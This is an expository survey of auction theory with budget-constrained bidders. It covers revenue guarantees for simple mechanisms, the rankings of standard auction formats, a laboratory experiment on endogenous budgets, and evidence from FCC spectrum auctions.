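Suppose a buyer values a good at 1,000 and has a budget of at least x with probability 1/x, for every x between 1 and 1,000. Any price p in this range sells with probability 1/p, so it earns 1 on average. The average budget is 1 + ln 1,000, or about 7.9. A seller who takes payment in advance can collect the buyer's whole budget by offering a b/1,000 chance of getting the good for any payment b. The best single price therefore earns about 13 per cent of the optimum.

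If the valuation and the highest budget are both a million, the share is 7 per cent, and it approaches zero as the range widens. *Selling to Non-linear Agents* (Feng, Hartline and Li, 2020) uses a rescaled version of this example to show that a single price can lose almost all of the revenue. Correlation between valuations and budgets does not contribute to the loss, because every buyer has the same valuation.

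A single price does have a guarantee if large budgets are rare enough. The usual condition is a monotone hazard rate, meaning that g(b)/(1 − G(b)) never falls as b rises, where G is the distribution of budgets and g its density. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions satisfy it. Under this condition, a buyer's budget is at least the average budget with a probability of at least 1/e, or 37 per cent, compared with 13 per cent in the example with budgets up to 1,000.

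*A Simple Mechanism for a Budget-Constrained Buyer* (Cheng, Gravin and colleagues, 2018) builds a guarantee on this fact. It assumes that budgets are independent of valuations, and the seller treats every buyer as having the average budget, b*. Let R be the best revenue from a buyer whose budget is known to be b*.

1. At least 37 per cent of buyers have b* or more. They can afford every offer meant for a budget of b*, so the seller earns at least R/e.
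2. A buyer with a known budget below b* would bring in at most R.
3. A buyer with a known budget b above b* would bring in at most R·b/b*. If the seller capped every price in that buyer's menu at b*, the buyer would pay either the same as before or b*, so the seller would keep at least a share b*/b of the revenue.
4. Averaged over all budgets, these limits add up to at most 2R, even for a seller who sees every budget.

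The mechanism earns the seller at least 1/(2e), or about 18 per cent, of the optimal revenue. For one good, it is a single price if Myerson's virtual valuation rises with the valuation.

Cheng and colleagues developed the argument for a seller with several different goods and one buyer, who values a set of goods at the sum of their individual values. When the budget is known and the values are independent, the seller can price each good separately or sell everything as one bundle, and the better of the two earns at least one eleventh of the optimum. Combined with the steps above, this guarantees about one sixtieth of the optimum when the budget is private.

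Part of the loss arises because a buyer who values the goods more can pay less. Suppose the budget is 10, and two goods cost 10 and 1. A buyer who values the first at 11 and the second at 0 buys the first and pays 10. If the buyer's value for the second rises to 3, the buyer gains more from the second good, cannot afford both, and pays 1. Cheng and colleagues limit this loss by capping every price at half the budget. The buyer then either spends at least half the budget or can afford everything they want.

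The guarantee fails if valuations for several goods can depend on the budget, even when every budget is too large to bind. Valuations that are independent at each budget can then be correlated overall, and neither selling the goods separately nor bundling them has a worst-case guarantee when valuations are correlated.

### One price per unit of probability

The seller in the first example collected every budget by setting a single price per unit. Feng and colleagues prove that with independent valuations and budgets, and a virtual valuation that rises with the valuation, the best unit price earns at least a third of the optimum, however thick the tail of the budget distribution. They allow payment in advance under both the unit price and the optimal mechanism. To prove the bound, they split the optimal menu at the unit price that would sell the same amount. That price earns at least as much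 as the part of the menu that costs less per unit, and some unit price, possibly a higher one, earns at least half as much as the part that costs more.

This result requires valuations and budgets to be independent. Suppose valuations lie between 1 and 100 with a density proportional to 1/v², and a buyer who values the good at v has a budget of 200 − v, so everyone can afford to pay their valuation. The best single price is 1, which earns 1, while the average valuation is 4.65. The seller can collect nearly all of that by charging slightly less than the reported valuation and, with a tiny probability, the whole reported budget, which works like a cash bond. The single price therefore earns only 21 per cent of the optimal revenue. If buyers may never pay more than their valuation, the seller cannot use this charge, budgets become irrelevant, and the price of 1 is optimal.

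For several bidders drawn from the same distribution, Feng and colleagues turn the unit price into a second-price auction with randomized bids. For each bidder with valuation v and budget b, the auctioneer draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and enters a bid of min(v, b/U). The reserve is the best unit price for a single buyer. Suppose the highest rival bid is 0.5, above the reserve. A bidder with a valuation of 0.9 and a budget of 0.2 then wins if U is at most 0.4, and pays 0.2 whether or not they win. Each bidder in effect buys as much probability of winning as they can afford at a unit price set by the others' bids, so reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy. With independent budgets, the auction earns at least about a fifth of the optimal revenue for one good, and this guarantee approaches a third as the number of units for sale grows.

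A seller who has only observed how much people buy at each unit price cannot tell whether low budgets, risk aversion or low valuations explain their choices. Feng and colleagues also prove that no mechanism guarantees such a seller more revenue than their auction, because the auction earns the same under every explanation and is optimal under the one in which buyers have no budget limits.

### Several bidders when only the winner pays

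*Bayesian Mechanism Design for Budget-Constrained Agents* proves that if losers never pay and the seller knows the budgets, running Myerson's auction on valuations capped at the budget earns at least half the optimal revenue. The proof splits the optimal revenue into the part paid by bidders who value the good at less than their budget and the part paid by bidders who value it at more. One auction on the capped valuations could collect at least the first part, and another could collect at least the second by charging those bidders their full budgets when they win. Myerson's auction is the best auction on the capped valuations, so it earns at least as much as either.

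When budgets are private, the seller also has to induce bidders to spend them. Let a bidder's limit be the lower of their valuation and budget, and let p* be the monopoly price, which a seller would charge a single buyer without a budget. For one good, the mechanism works as follows:

1. The bidder with the highest limit gets the right to buy. Let T be the second-highest limit.
2. The bidder may choose any price t between T and p*/3, and can then buy the good at that price with probability 1/3 + 2t/p*.
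3. If T is above p*/3, the seller charges T for certain.

With p* = 60 and T = 5, the bidder has a 50 per cent chance of buying at 5, a 67 per cent chance at 10, and is certain to buy at 20. The chance rises so quickly with the price that anyone with a valuation of at least p* chooses the most expensive offer they can afford. A bidder with a valuation of 60 and a budget of 12 chooses a 73 per cent chance of buying at 12.

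The proof assumes that valuations are independent of budgets and have a monotone hazard rate, so a bidder's valuation is at least p* with probability at least 1/e. The optimal auction might sell to a bidder that this mechanism passes over, but that bidder's limit is at most T, and the menu earns at least T/3. If T is below p*, the optimal auction collects from the chosen bidder at most p* or the bidder's budget, whichever is lower. When the chosen bidder's valuation is at least p*, a bidder who is short of money wins with probability at least one third and pays the entire budget on winning, while any other bidder pays at least p*/3 for certain. The optimal auction's revenue is therefore at most 3 times the menu's revenue from the bidders passed over and at most 3e times the menu's revenue from the chosen bidder. These add up to 3(1 + e), or about 11.2, so the mechanism earns at least about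 9 per cent of the optimum.

The same guarantee holds for several identical units and for some more complicated limits on supply. A guarantee also holds without the hazard-rate condition if each bidder's median valuation is at least a fixed fraction of their highest possible budget, but it then depends on that fraction.

### Menus with a limited number of offers

These lottery menus are easy to describe but contain infinitely many offers. Carbajal and Mu'alem measure simplicity by menu size instead, which determines how much information the buyer has to send to the seller. They ask how many offers a seller needs when a single buyer pays only on winning. If valuations and budgets both lie between L and H, with L above zero, the seller can earn at least a share 1 − ε of the optimum with a menu of at most

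(1 + ⌊log₁₊ε(H/L)⌋)²

offers, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. For H/L = 100 and ε = 0.1, the logarithm is 48.3, so the limit is 49² = 2,401 offers. The limit grows slowly with the range. If H/L rises to 10,000, it increases only to 9,409. The result holds for any correlation between valuations and budgets.

The proof replaces the real buyer with a rounded one.

1. Round each valuation and each budget down to the nearest of L, 1.1L, 1.21L and so on. With H/L = 100 there are 49 such levels, so the rounded buyer has at most 2,401 possible types and the best menu for them needs at most one offer per type.
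2. Imagine another buyer whose valuation and budget are the real ones divided by 1.1. Dividing everything by 1.1 also divides the optimal revenue by 1.1, so this buyer is worth 91 per cent of the real one.
3. The rounded buyer has at least as high a valuation and budget as the scaled-down buyer, so the best menu for the rounded buyer earns at least 91 per cent of the original optimum.
4. The real buyer has at least as high a valuation and budget as the rounded one. Offering the real buyer the menu from step 1 therefore earns at least as much again.

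Steps 3 and 4 rely on revenue monotonicity, the earlier result that without a bond, richer or keener buyers never pay less on average, as long as indifferent buyers choose the offer that earns the seller more. Discounting every price by the same small percentage breaks ties this way, and the lost revenue fits within the gap between 91 and 90 per cent. Revenue monotonicity can fail with several goods, as in the example where a buyer switched from a good priced at 10 to one priced at 1.

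The limit is loose for most distributions. Suppose budgets lie between 1 and 1,000, as in the first example, and the valuation is far higher than any budget. Cheaper offers can give buyers the item with a probability only slightly below 1, because even a tiny reduction deters richer buyers from choosing them. The best menu of n offers spaces its prices at equal ratios from 1 to 1,000 and earns nearly the following amounts.

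| Number of offers | Revenue | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 13% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 25% |
| 5 | 4.29 | 54% |
| 10 | 5.82 | 74% |
| 20 | 6.79 | 86% |
| 50 | 7.44 | 94% |
| Unlimited | 7.91 | 100% |

Here 29 offers are enough for 90 per cent of the optimum, while the general limit for a range of 1,000 is 5,329.

### Distributions that defeat every short menu

A menu of n offers earns at most n times as much as the best single price. An offer that costs p on average attracts only buyers whose valuation and budget are both at least p, and a single price of p would sell to all of them. In the example, a menu of n offers therefore earns at most n, but the optimal revenue grows without limit as the highest budget rises.

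Carbajal and Mu'alem use a version with k possible budgets, each 2k times as large as the one before and about 2k times as rare. For k = 5, the budgets run from 10 to 100,000, and the valuation is a million. Nine buyers in ten have the lowest budget, and one in 10,000 has the highest. Any single price equal to one of the budgets earns 10. A menu that charges winners their whole budget, with the chance of winning rising from 60 per cent for the lowest budget to 100 per cent for the highest in steps of 10 points, earns 37. In general, n offers earn at most 4(n + 1)/k of the optimal revenue, so ten offers earn at most 4.4 per cent of it when there are 1,000 budgets. The guarantee is therefore zero for any fixed number of offers, and it remains zero if the number of offers grows less than proportionally with the number of budgets.

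Dividing all the valuations and budgets by the same constant does not change these shares, so the same failure occurs when they all lie between 0 and 1. Only the ratio between the largest and smallest amounts matters, so the positive result needs a lower limit above zero as well as an upper limit.

For each of these distributions, some finite menu does well, but no fixed number of offers is enough for all of them. Carbajal and Mu'alem also construct distributions for which every finite menu fails. In one, the valuation is 4ⁱ and the budget 2ⁱ with probability 1/2ⁱ, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For every i, the seller offers a chance of 1 − 1/2ⁱ at a price of 2ⁱ, payable on winning. Each type contributes 1 − 1/2ⁱ to the average revenue, so the total is infinite. No single price earns more than 2, so n offers earn at most 2n.

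A menu can earn infinitely more than the best single price even when valuations and budgets are independent. Carbajal and Mu'alem keep the same budgets but let the valuation be 4ⁱ with probability 1/(i(i + 1)), independently of the budget. The same menu again has infinite average revenue, but the total grows very slowly as offers are added. The first 40 offers, with prices up to about a trillion, together earn 4.25, compared with 2 from the best single price.

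Such an example requires infinite revenue. No buyer pays more than the lower of their valuation and budget. If that amount has a finite average, the seller can ignore buyers with extremely large or small valuations or budgets and lose almost no revenue. The remaining buyers' valuations and budgets lie between some L and H, so the rounding argument gives a finite menu whose revenue is as close to the optimum as the seller likes.

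The positive and negative results are therefore compatible. A short menu works when valuations and budgets lie within a fixed range, and a single price works when the distribution of budgets has a thin tail. A short menu fails when the money is spread evenly over an unlimited range of budgets, because each offer then captures only a small part of it. Feng and colleagues' unit price and the lottery menu for several bidders can handle that spread because they contain an offer for every budget.

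Some simplifications can lose most of the revenue even when valuations and budgets lie in a fixed range. The rule that no buyer may prefer a deal they cannot afford also has a guarantee of zero over all distributions, and it reduced revenue from 99 to 1 in an earlier example where valuations and budgets lay between 1 and 101. For that range, the rounding argument gives a menu that earns 90 per cent of the optimum under the ordinary truth-telling constraint.

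### Worst cases and ordinary cases

The negative results rely on unusual distributions, in which each step up in budget brings in about the same expected revenue as the last, over many orders of magnitude. The positive results can be too pessimistic because their proofs multiply losses that rarely occur together. For example, in Cheng and colleagues' argument, the seller loses a factor of e because many buyers have budgets below the average, and another factor of 2 because the proof compares the seller with one who knows every budget.

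When valuations and budgets are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the optimal revenue with payment in advance is 0.193, and no winner-pays menu can earn more. The table compares each mechanism's guarantee for one buyer with its revenue in this case.

| Mechanism | Guaranteed share | Revenue | Share of 0.193 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single price | 18% | 0.148 | 77% |
| Lottery menu, paid only on winning | 12% | 0.107 | 56% |
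| Unit price, paid in advance | 33% | 0.1925 | 99.6% |

The single price has its guarantee only because uniform budgets have a thin tail. Without that condition its guarantee is zero, while the lottery menu's guarantee holds for any budget distribution. With uniform budgets, however, the single price earns more, because the lottery menu never charges more than a third of the monopoly price, a limit that protects revenue under unfavourable distributions. A seller who ranked the two mechanisms by their guarantees over all budget distributions would therefore choose the lottery menu and earn less.

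Feng and colleagues also computed an example with 200 buyers, 20 units, and the same uniform distributions. The seller approaches buyers one at a time and quotes a unit price until the units run out. The theorem guarantees about 30 per cent of the optimum, but in this example the mechanism achieves at least 91 per cent. They regard the exact constants as less informative than the comparison between families of distributions. That comparison implies that a seller who already knows how much people buy at each unit price has much more to gain from learning whether budgets are correlated with valuations than from learning that buyers have budgets.

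## Standard auctions: equilibrium predictions and laboratory tests

Sellers usually choose an auction format that bidders already know. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the highest losing bid. An open ascending auction has roughly the same result, because the price stops rising when the last rival drops out. Economists compare first-price and second-price auctions with the all-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids.

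Without budget limits, second-price, first-price and all-pay auctions earn the seller the same revenue on average, a result called revenue equivalence. Suppose two bidders have valuations drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A bidder with a valuation of 0.8 bids 0.8 in the second-price auction, 0.4 in the first-price auction and 0.32 in the all-pay auction. In each auction, this bidder wins with probability 0.8 and pays 0.32 on average. Averaged over all valuations, the seller earns ⅓ in each.

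This result no longer holds with budgets because the bids differ across auction formats. With a budget of 0.35, this bidder could still place the all-pay bid but neither of the others.

### The revenue ranking

Che and Gale (1998), in *Standard Auctions with Financially Constrained Bidders*, proved that when valuations and budgets are both private, a first-price auction earns more revenue and produces more surplus than a second-price auction. They attribute the difference to how often budgets bind. Che and Gale (1996) had given the same reason for why all-pay auctions earn more than first-price auctions. Che and Gale (2006) later developed a way to compare formats when bidders differ in several respects at once.

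Take the same two bidders and let their budgets be uniform between ½ and 1, independently of their valuations. In the first-price auction nobody wants to bid more than ½, so budgets never matter and the seller earns ⅓. In the second-price auction each bidder bids the lower of their valuation and budget, and the price is the lower of the two bids. A bid exceeds t with probability 1 − t if t is below ½, and with probability 2(1 − t)² if t is above ½. The average price is the integral of the chance that both bids exceed t:

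∫ from 0 to ½ of (1 − t)² dt + ∫ from ½ to 1 of 4(1 − t)⁴ dt = 7/24 + 1/40 = 19/60.

The second-price auction therefore earns 0.317, or 5 per cent less than the first-price auction. Total surplus falls from 80/120 to 79/120, because a bidder with the higher valuation sometimes loses to one with more money. The bidders' surplus rises from 40/120 to 41/120.

The all-pay auction also earns ⅓ here, since all-pay bids never exceed ½ either. Tighter budgets separate all three formats.

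| Two bidders | Second-price | First-price | All-pay | No budget limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuations uniform on 0 to 1, budgets uniform on ½ to 1 | 0.317 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Valuations uniform on 0 to 1, known budgets of ¼ | 0.193 | 0.235 | 0.292 | 0.333 |
| Known valuations of 2, budgets uniform on 0 to 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 2.000 |

The second row is Maskin's example. Ties start at a valuation of ¼ in the second-price auction, ⅓ in the first-price auction and ½ in the all-pay auction.

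The third row, except for the all-pay figure, comes from Che and Gale (1994), *Auctions with Budget-Constrained Buyers*. The revenue gap in this row has a different cause. The good is worth so much more than anyone has that both bidders bid their entire budgets in every format, so the budgets bind equally often. The second-price auction collects only the smaller budget, the first-price auction collects the larger one, and the all-pay auction collects both, which is the most any mechanism could collect. Two auctions that always pick the same winner can raise different amounts because a bidder's surplus depends on how tightly the budget binds as well as on who wins.

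Che and Gale mention one real-world comparison. The US Bureau of Land Management tried first-price sealed bids for timber rights and found that winning bids were higher on average. It went back to oral ascending auctions because the industry strongly preferred them. Both facts are consistent with the theory but weak evidence for it, since risk-averse bidders would also bid more in a first-price auction even if they had plenty of money.

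### Jumps in first-price bids

Kotowski (2020), in *First-price auctions with budget constraints*, shows that it may not be an equilibrium for each bidder to bid the lower of their budget and the bid they would make without budget limits. In his example, two bidders have valuations uniform between 0 and 1, and each has a budget of ¼ or ¾ with equal probability. Without budget limits, each would bid half their valuation. If both bid that amount, capped at their budget, a bidder with a budget of ¾ and a valuation just below ½ bids slightly less than ¼ and wins about half of the time. Bidding slightly more than ¼ instead would beat every rival with the small budget and raise the chance of winning to more than ¾.

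In the equilibrium, everyone with a valuation up to ⅓ bids half of it. At a valuation of ⅓, the bid of a bidder with the larger budget jumps from 1/6 to just above ¼. Bidders with the smaller budget cannot match that, so they compete among themselves with bids between 1/6 and 0.19. Once their valuation passes 11/27, or about 0.41, they bid their entire budget of ¼ and hope to win a tie.

A rich bidder with a valuation between ⅓ and 5/9 bids more than it would without budgets. At higher valuations it bids less, because only another rich bidder can compete. With a valuation of 1, it bids 0.39 instead of 0.50. The first-price auction still earns more than the second-price auction in this example, 0.267 compared with 0.227.

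Bids can also jump when budgets vary continuously. In another of Kotowski's examples, each bidder has a private signal uniform between 0 and 1, the good is worth the sum of the two signals to both, and budgets are uniform between 0.2 and 2. A rich bidder's bid jumps from 0.181 to 0.286 when their signal reaches 0.181. The first-price auction earns 0.64 and the second-price auction 0.58. If budgets start at zero, bids do not jump, and the auctions earn 0.57 and 0.48 respectively. Kotowski proves that the simple rule works with two bidders when budgets start at zero and their density never increases. Che and Gale's 1998 analysis already included a condition of this kind, and Kotowski notes that other researchers have since questioned whether one of its lemmas holds without further assumptions.

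The first-price auction can also have more than one equilibrium. Kotowski gives an example in which both bidders have a known budget of ⅓, the good is again worth the sum of their signals, and low signals are more common than high ones. In one equilibrium, everybody bids ⅓. In the other, bidders with signals up to 1/9 bid two thirds of their signal, and the rest bid ⅓. Both equilibria exist because a bidder with a low signal wants to jump to ⅓ only if the other bidder would do the same. The seller earns 0.333 in the first equilibrium and about 0.300 in the second.

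For the same reason, the best reserve price depends on the share of bidders with small budgets. In the example with budgets of ¼ and ¾, if fewer than about 32 per cent of bidders have the small budget, the best reserve is ½, as it would be without budget limits. If more do, the best reserve drops below ¼, because a higher one would exclude all of them.

The revenue ranking also depends on bidders' information being independent. If one bidder's high signal makes high signals more likely for the others, as when several oil companies test the same field, a second-price auction earns more than a first-price auction without budget limits. With budget limits, the two effects oppose each other, and Kotowski concludes that no general ranking exists.

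### Selling two goods in a row

When a seller holds several auctions, bidders have a reason to make their rivals spend. *Sequential Auctions with Budget-Constrained Bidders* (Jeitschko and Severinov, 2013) analyses two second-price auctions held one after the other with the same two bidders. Suppose each good is worth 4 or 5 to a bidder with equal probability, bidders learn their valuation for a good just before its sale, and each is known to have a budget of 6 for the two goods.

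Whoever wins the first good will have too little left to win the second, so the loser gets the second good for whatever the winner has left. Losing therefore has some value, and it is worth more when the winner has paid more. A bidder who values the first good at 5 bids 3.25, the price at which winning and losing are equally attractive. A bidder who values it at 4 bids randomly between 2.875 and 3.25, because a lower bid risks leaving the rival with too much money and a higher bid is more likely to win a good that the bidder doesn't value highly.

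If the first good sells for 3.10, the second sells for the remaining 2.90. The seller always collects 6, one bidder's budget, compared with 8.50 on average if neither bidder had a budget limit. The bidders' combined surplus rises from 1 to 3.25. Bidders can therefore benefit from having little money, as long as everyone knows it. *Essays on Auction Theory* (Burkett, 2012) describes a related result from Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna's 2001 model of a sale of several goods. Bidders in the model know everything about one another and can choose any budget at no cost, and in every equilibrium at least one of them chooses a budget that restricts their own bidding.

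The revenue ranking can reverse when bidders try to drain a rival's budget. In a 1988 paper they described as an experimental study, Carolyn Pitchik and Andrew Schotter examined two bidders competing for two goods sold in sequence. As Che and Gale summarise the theory, the loser's bid sets the price in a second-price auction, so a bidder who pushes up the first price leaves the rival with less to spend on the second good. Bidders therefore compete harder for the first good than they would under first-price rules, where a losing bid costs the rival nothing, and the second-price sequence earns more.

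In these models, bidders know one another's budgets. A bidder who had to guess them and only wanted to raise the price could easily bid too high and win the good.

### Borrowing, default and resale

The ranking so far relies on hard budgets, but Che and Gale found that the first-price auction also raises more revenue than the second-price auction when bidders can borrow. In the simpler case where only budgets differ, they note in their 1994 paper that this holds as long as some bidders prefer not to borrow. If the interest rate is so low that everyone borrows, revenue equivalence holds again.

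The timing of the loan matters. Suppose that two bidders with valuations uniform between 0 and 1 have no money and must borrow the full amount of their bids before the auction, at a cost of 10 cents per dollar whether or not they spend it. The bidder with the higher valuation still wins in every format. Because bidders must have no incentive to misreport their valuations, a bidder with valuation v earns an average surplus of v²/2, as without budgets. The average payment and the borrowing cost therefore add up to v²/2.

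| Format | Bid at valuation v | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | v − 0.1 + 0.1e^(−10v) | 0.251 |
| First-price | v²/(2v + 0.2) | 0.291 |
| All-pay | v²/2.2 | 0.303 |

Bidders are equally well off in all three formats, so the seller bears the whole cost of the money that bidders raise. That cost is highest in the second-price auction, where bids are highest and much of the money goes unspent. The formats rank the same way as they do with fixed budgets, even though bidders here choose their own budgets.

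The predictions change more when bidders can default. Zheng (2001), in *High Bids and Broke Winners*, finds that if the interest rate is above a threshold, bidders with large budgets win and bankruptcy is unlikely. Below the threshold, the bidder with the least money wins and is also the most likely to go bankrupt.

Low interest rates favour the bidder with the least to lose. Suppose that a good will turn out to be worth either 20 or nothing, with equal probability, and that bidders find out only after paying. One bidder has 2 and the other has 10, and a bidder who can't repay a loan loses only what they had. With interest-free loans, the poorer bidder can bid as much as 18 and break even, since they gain 2 if the good is valuable and lose 2 if it is not. The richer bidder breaks even at 10. At an interest rate of 100 per cent, which a lender would need to cover its losses here, both break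 even at 10. At higher rates the richer bidder can bid more. The seller's revenue also depends on the winner's ability to pay.

Resale can remove the dominant strategy in a second-price auction, which is otherwise to bid the lower of one's valuation and budget. De Frutos and Espinosa, in *Auctioning big facilities under financial constraints*, study buyers who know each other's wealth and can sell shares in what they win. For example, buyer A values a facility at 20 and has 5, while buyer B values it at 8 and has 3. Under the usual strategy, B would bid 3, and A would win and keep the whole facility. If B bids 7 instead, A wins but is short by 2. To raise the money, A might sell B a one-third share for 2, which is worth 2.67 to B. B gains by pushing the price above A's budget, so the usual strategy is no longer an equilibrium. Bidding more than 3 is risky for B, who would have to find the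 money if A dropped out early.

### Budgets that a firm sets for its own bidder

All the fixed-budget results assume that a bidder's budget stays the same when the seller changes the auction format. This makes sense if the budget is all the money a person has. But many bidders work for firms, and a firm can set a different spending limit for a different format.

Burkett (2015), in *Endogenous budget constraints in auctions*, builds this choice into the model. A manager bids on behalf of a firm and values the good more than the firm does, perhaps because running a larger business is attractive in itself. A good worth t to the manager is worth δt to the firm, where δ is less than 1. The firm's board knows about this bias but sees only a rough signal of the good's value, and it uses that signal to set a cap on the bid. The manager then learns t and bids the usual amount for the auction format,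 or the cap if that is lower.

In a second-price auction, raising the cap slightly from c makes a difference only when the manager's valuation is above c and the best rival bid is almost exactly c. In that case the firm wins the good and pays c. The board therefore raises the cap until c equals the average worth of the good to the firm in the cases where the cap binds:

c = δ · E[t | t ≥ c].

Suppose δ is 0.4 and the board learns from its signal that the manager's valuation is uniform between 0 and 200. A cap of 50 binds when the valuation is between 50 and 200. The average valuation in that range is 125, which is worth 0.4 × 125 = 50 to the firm, so 50 is the right cap.

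In a first-price auction, a cap of 50 would have no effect, because managers bid well below their valuations. In the version of this example that Burkett and two colleagues later used in the laboratory, an uncapped manager never bids more than about 27. The board sets a cap of about 22, which is what a manager with a valuation of 50 would bid. The cap restrains the same managers in both formats, so the same firm wins. Average payments are also equal, by the usual argument with each manager's valuation replaced by the lower of t and 50. The same reasoning applies to an all-pay auction, where the cap would be about 19.

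When the firms' information is independent, revenue equivalence thus holds again, and the seller gains nothing by choosing a format with lower bids. When their information is positively related, boards expect to pay less in a first-price auction and relax the cap, which makes the first-price auction more efficient. Burkett gives an example of this kind in which the second-price auction earns more, the opposite of Che and Gale's ranking.

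Burkett also considers a soft budget, where the board charges the manager 1/δ for every dollar the firm pays ($2.50 if δ is 0.4) instead of setting a cap. A manager who values the good at 100 is then charged 100 when the price is 40, and so bids as the board would if it knew everything the manager knows. The good always goes to the firm that values it most, and the standard results for auctions without budgets apply. Few firms could charge their managers like this, which is one reason to study the cap.

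The effect of the auction format on revenue therefore depends on why bidders have budgets. If money is costly to raise, formats with lower bids save some of that cost and the seller benefits. If the budget exists to control an employee, the firm adjusts it to the format and the advantage disappears, provided the firm knows the format when it sets the cap. An annual spending limit that covers many auctions would work more like a fixed budget.

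Burkett and his colleagues suggest that this may help to explain why sellers of valuable assets hardly ever use all-pay auctions, even though these auctions earn the most of the three formats when budgets are exogenous. Burkett's *Optimally constraining a bidder* (2016) repeats that standard finding. The explanation is incomplete, since equal revenue would make sellers indifferent to all-pay auctions rather than reluctant to use them.

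### The laboratory test

Ausubel, Burkett and Filiz-Ozbay (2017), in *An experiment on auctions with endogenous budget constraints*, tested whether people who set budgets take the auction format into account. Burkett's dissertation contains an earlier version with the full design and results. The subjects were 320 undergraduates at the University of Maryland, in 20 sessions of 16. Each played 30 auctions, the last 25 for money, and earned a little over $20 on average.

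Half of the sessions used first-price rules and half used second-price rules. In ten of the sessions, eight students played boards and eight played managers, and the software matched them into new pairs in each round. In the other ten, all 16 students played boards, and computers bid for them according to the equilibrium strategy. Two firms competed in each auction.

A board saw a signal s between 0 and 100, knew that the good's value to the firm was equally likely to be anything from 0 to s, and then chose a cap. The manager, to whom the good was worth 2.5 times as much as to the firm, learned the actual value and bid up to the cap. The example above uses these numbers with s equal to 80.

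| | Second-price | First-price |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the cap per unit of signal: theory | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Student managers | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Computer managers | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Average revenue: theory | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Student managers | 18.1 | 24.3 |
| Computer managers | 18.8 | 23.2 |

Boards set much lower caps in first-price than in second-price auctions, as Burkett's theory predicts. Average caps, relative to the signals, were lower in every first-price session than in any second-price session. With five sessions per treatment, the reported significance level of 0.004 is therefore the smallest the test can produce. With computer managers, caps rose 56 per cent more slowly with the signal in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, which is the difference the theory predicts. With student managers, they rose 42 per cent more slowly.

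In the sessions with computer managers, the researchers could work out the valuation at which each cap started to bind. In theory, this valuation is 0.63 times the signal in both formats. The estimates were about 0.96 times the signal and differed by only 0.001 between formats. Boards thus restrained the same managers in both formats, but fewer than the theory predicts.

The caps were also noisy. In the second-price auctions with computer managers, nearly a tenth of the caps were more than twice the signal, although the good could never be worth more than the signal to the firm. The researchers suggest that students got less feedback about this mistake in second-price auctions. An excessive cap hurts the firm there only if the rival also bids high, while in a first-price auction a high bid by the firm's own manager is enough.

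Revenue equivalence failed. The first-price auction earned about a third more than the second-price auction with student managers and about a quarter more with computer managers. Che and Gale also rank the first-price auction higher, but the cause here is different, because their ranking assumes that budgets do not respond to the format, and here they clearly did. Burkett and his colleagues prove that, in their setting, the first-price auction earns more if caps are too generous by the same proportion in both formats. Earlier experiments without budgets had also found that people bid more than the theory predicts in first-price auctions, and in the 2017 paper the revenue gap exists with and without budgets.

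The differences in efficiency were small. With student managers, the good went to the firm that valued it more in 85 per cent of first-price auctions and 80 per cent of second-price auctions, a difference that was not statistically significant. The theoretical prediction was 87 per cent.

In 2018, Shachar Kariv and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which the good has the same value to everyone and only the bidders' fixed budgets are private. According to Kotowski, their results corroborate the equilibrium that Che and Gale predicted.

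Experimenters assign the valuations, so they know what every bidder should do and whether the right bidder won. Researchers studying records of real auctions see only the bids, and usually cannot tell whether a bidder ran out of money or lost interest. Experimenters also assign subjects to formats, so a difference in caps between formats must come from the rules and not from the kind of firm that enters each type of auction.

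The same control limits what the results can show about firms. The Maryland students knew exactly how biased their managers were and how values were distributed, and they could see the outcomes of 25 similar auctions in under two hours. A real board may authorise one large bid in several years and can only guess at its manager's motives. Raising a cap also cost the students nothing, so the experiment tests whether people who use a budget to control someone else adjust it to the auction rules. It cannot show how many real budgets serve that purpose and how many exist because money is hard to obtain.

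## Observed markets: spectrum licences and online advertising

Bidders in real auctions usually keep their budgets private, so researchers have to infer them from bids or rely on what bidders reveal later. Most of the evidence comes from two markets. In US auctions of radio spectrum, economists can search the bids for signs that bidders are short of money. On advertising platforms, advertisers state a budget and software spends it for them, so the budget is an explicit report, much as in a direct mechanism.

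### Inferring budgets from bids for spectrum

In December 1994 the US Federal Communications Commission began auctioning 99 licences for mobile telephone services. Thirty bidders qualified, and the winners spent more than $7 billion. Salant (1997), in *Up in the Air*, describes how he and his colleagues planned the bidding for GTE, then one of the world's largest telecommunications firms. The team took GTE's own budget and valuations as given and had to guess its rivals' interests, valuations and budgets. In the models, too, bidders know their own budgets but not those of their rivals. Salant's account comes from a single participant, however, and cannot show how much budgets changed the outcome.

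Bidders may be able to work out their rivals' combined budgets during an auction. Bulow, Levin and Milgrom (2009), in *Winning Play in Spectrum Auctions*, study FCC auctions in which the prices of all licences rise together over many rounds. They define a bidder's exposure as the amount it would owe if all its current bids won. As prices rise, a bidder with a fixed budget that wants many licences bids on fewer of them, so its exposure levels off at about its budget. If most of the money belongs to such bidders, total exposure approaches the final revenue long before the sum of the leading bids does.

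In the FCC's 2006 sale of 1,122 licences, total exposure peaked at $14.2 billion in round 11, and the auction raised $13.9 billion. Analysts had forecast between $7 billion and $15 billion. From round 15 onwards, total exposure predicted final revenue to within 10 per cent, although the total price in round 15 was still 40 per cent below its final value. In nine of ten FCC auctions, exposure reached 90 per cent of final revenue while the winning bids still totalled less than half of it.

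Budgets make revenue easier to predict because a bidder with a fixed amount to spend buys half as much when prices double. Bulow and colleagues give an example in which the licences currently sell for $10 billion and total exposure is $15 billion. If bidders with fixed budgets account for $10 billion of that exposure, final revenue will be between $13.5 billion and $16.5 billion under a wide range of assumptions about how the other bidders respond to prices. Without fixed budgets, revenue could be anywhere from about $12 billion to nearly twice that under the same assumptions.

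The forecast failed in the FCC's 2008 sale of 700 MHz spectrum, where exposure peaked at $25.6 billion but revenue was $19.6 billion. Google accounted for $4.7 billion of the gap. It wanted the price of one national package to reach $4.6 billion because the winner would then have to open its network to outside devices and software, and it stopped bidding once Verizon had outbid it.

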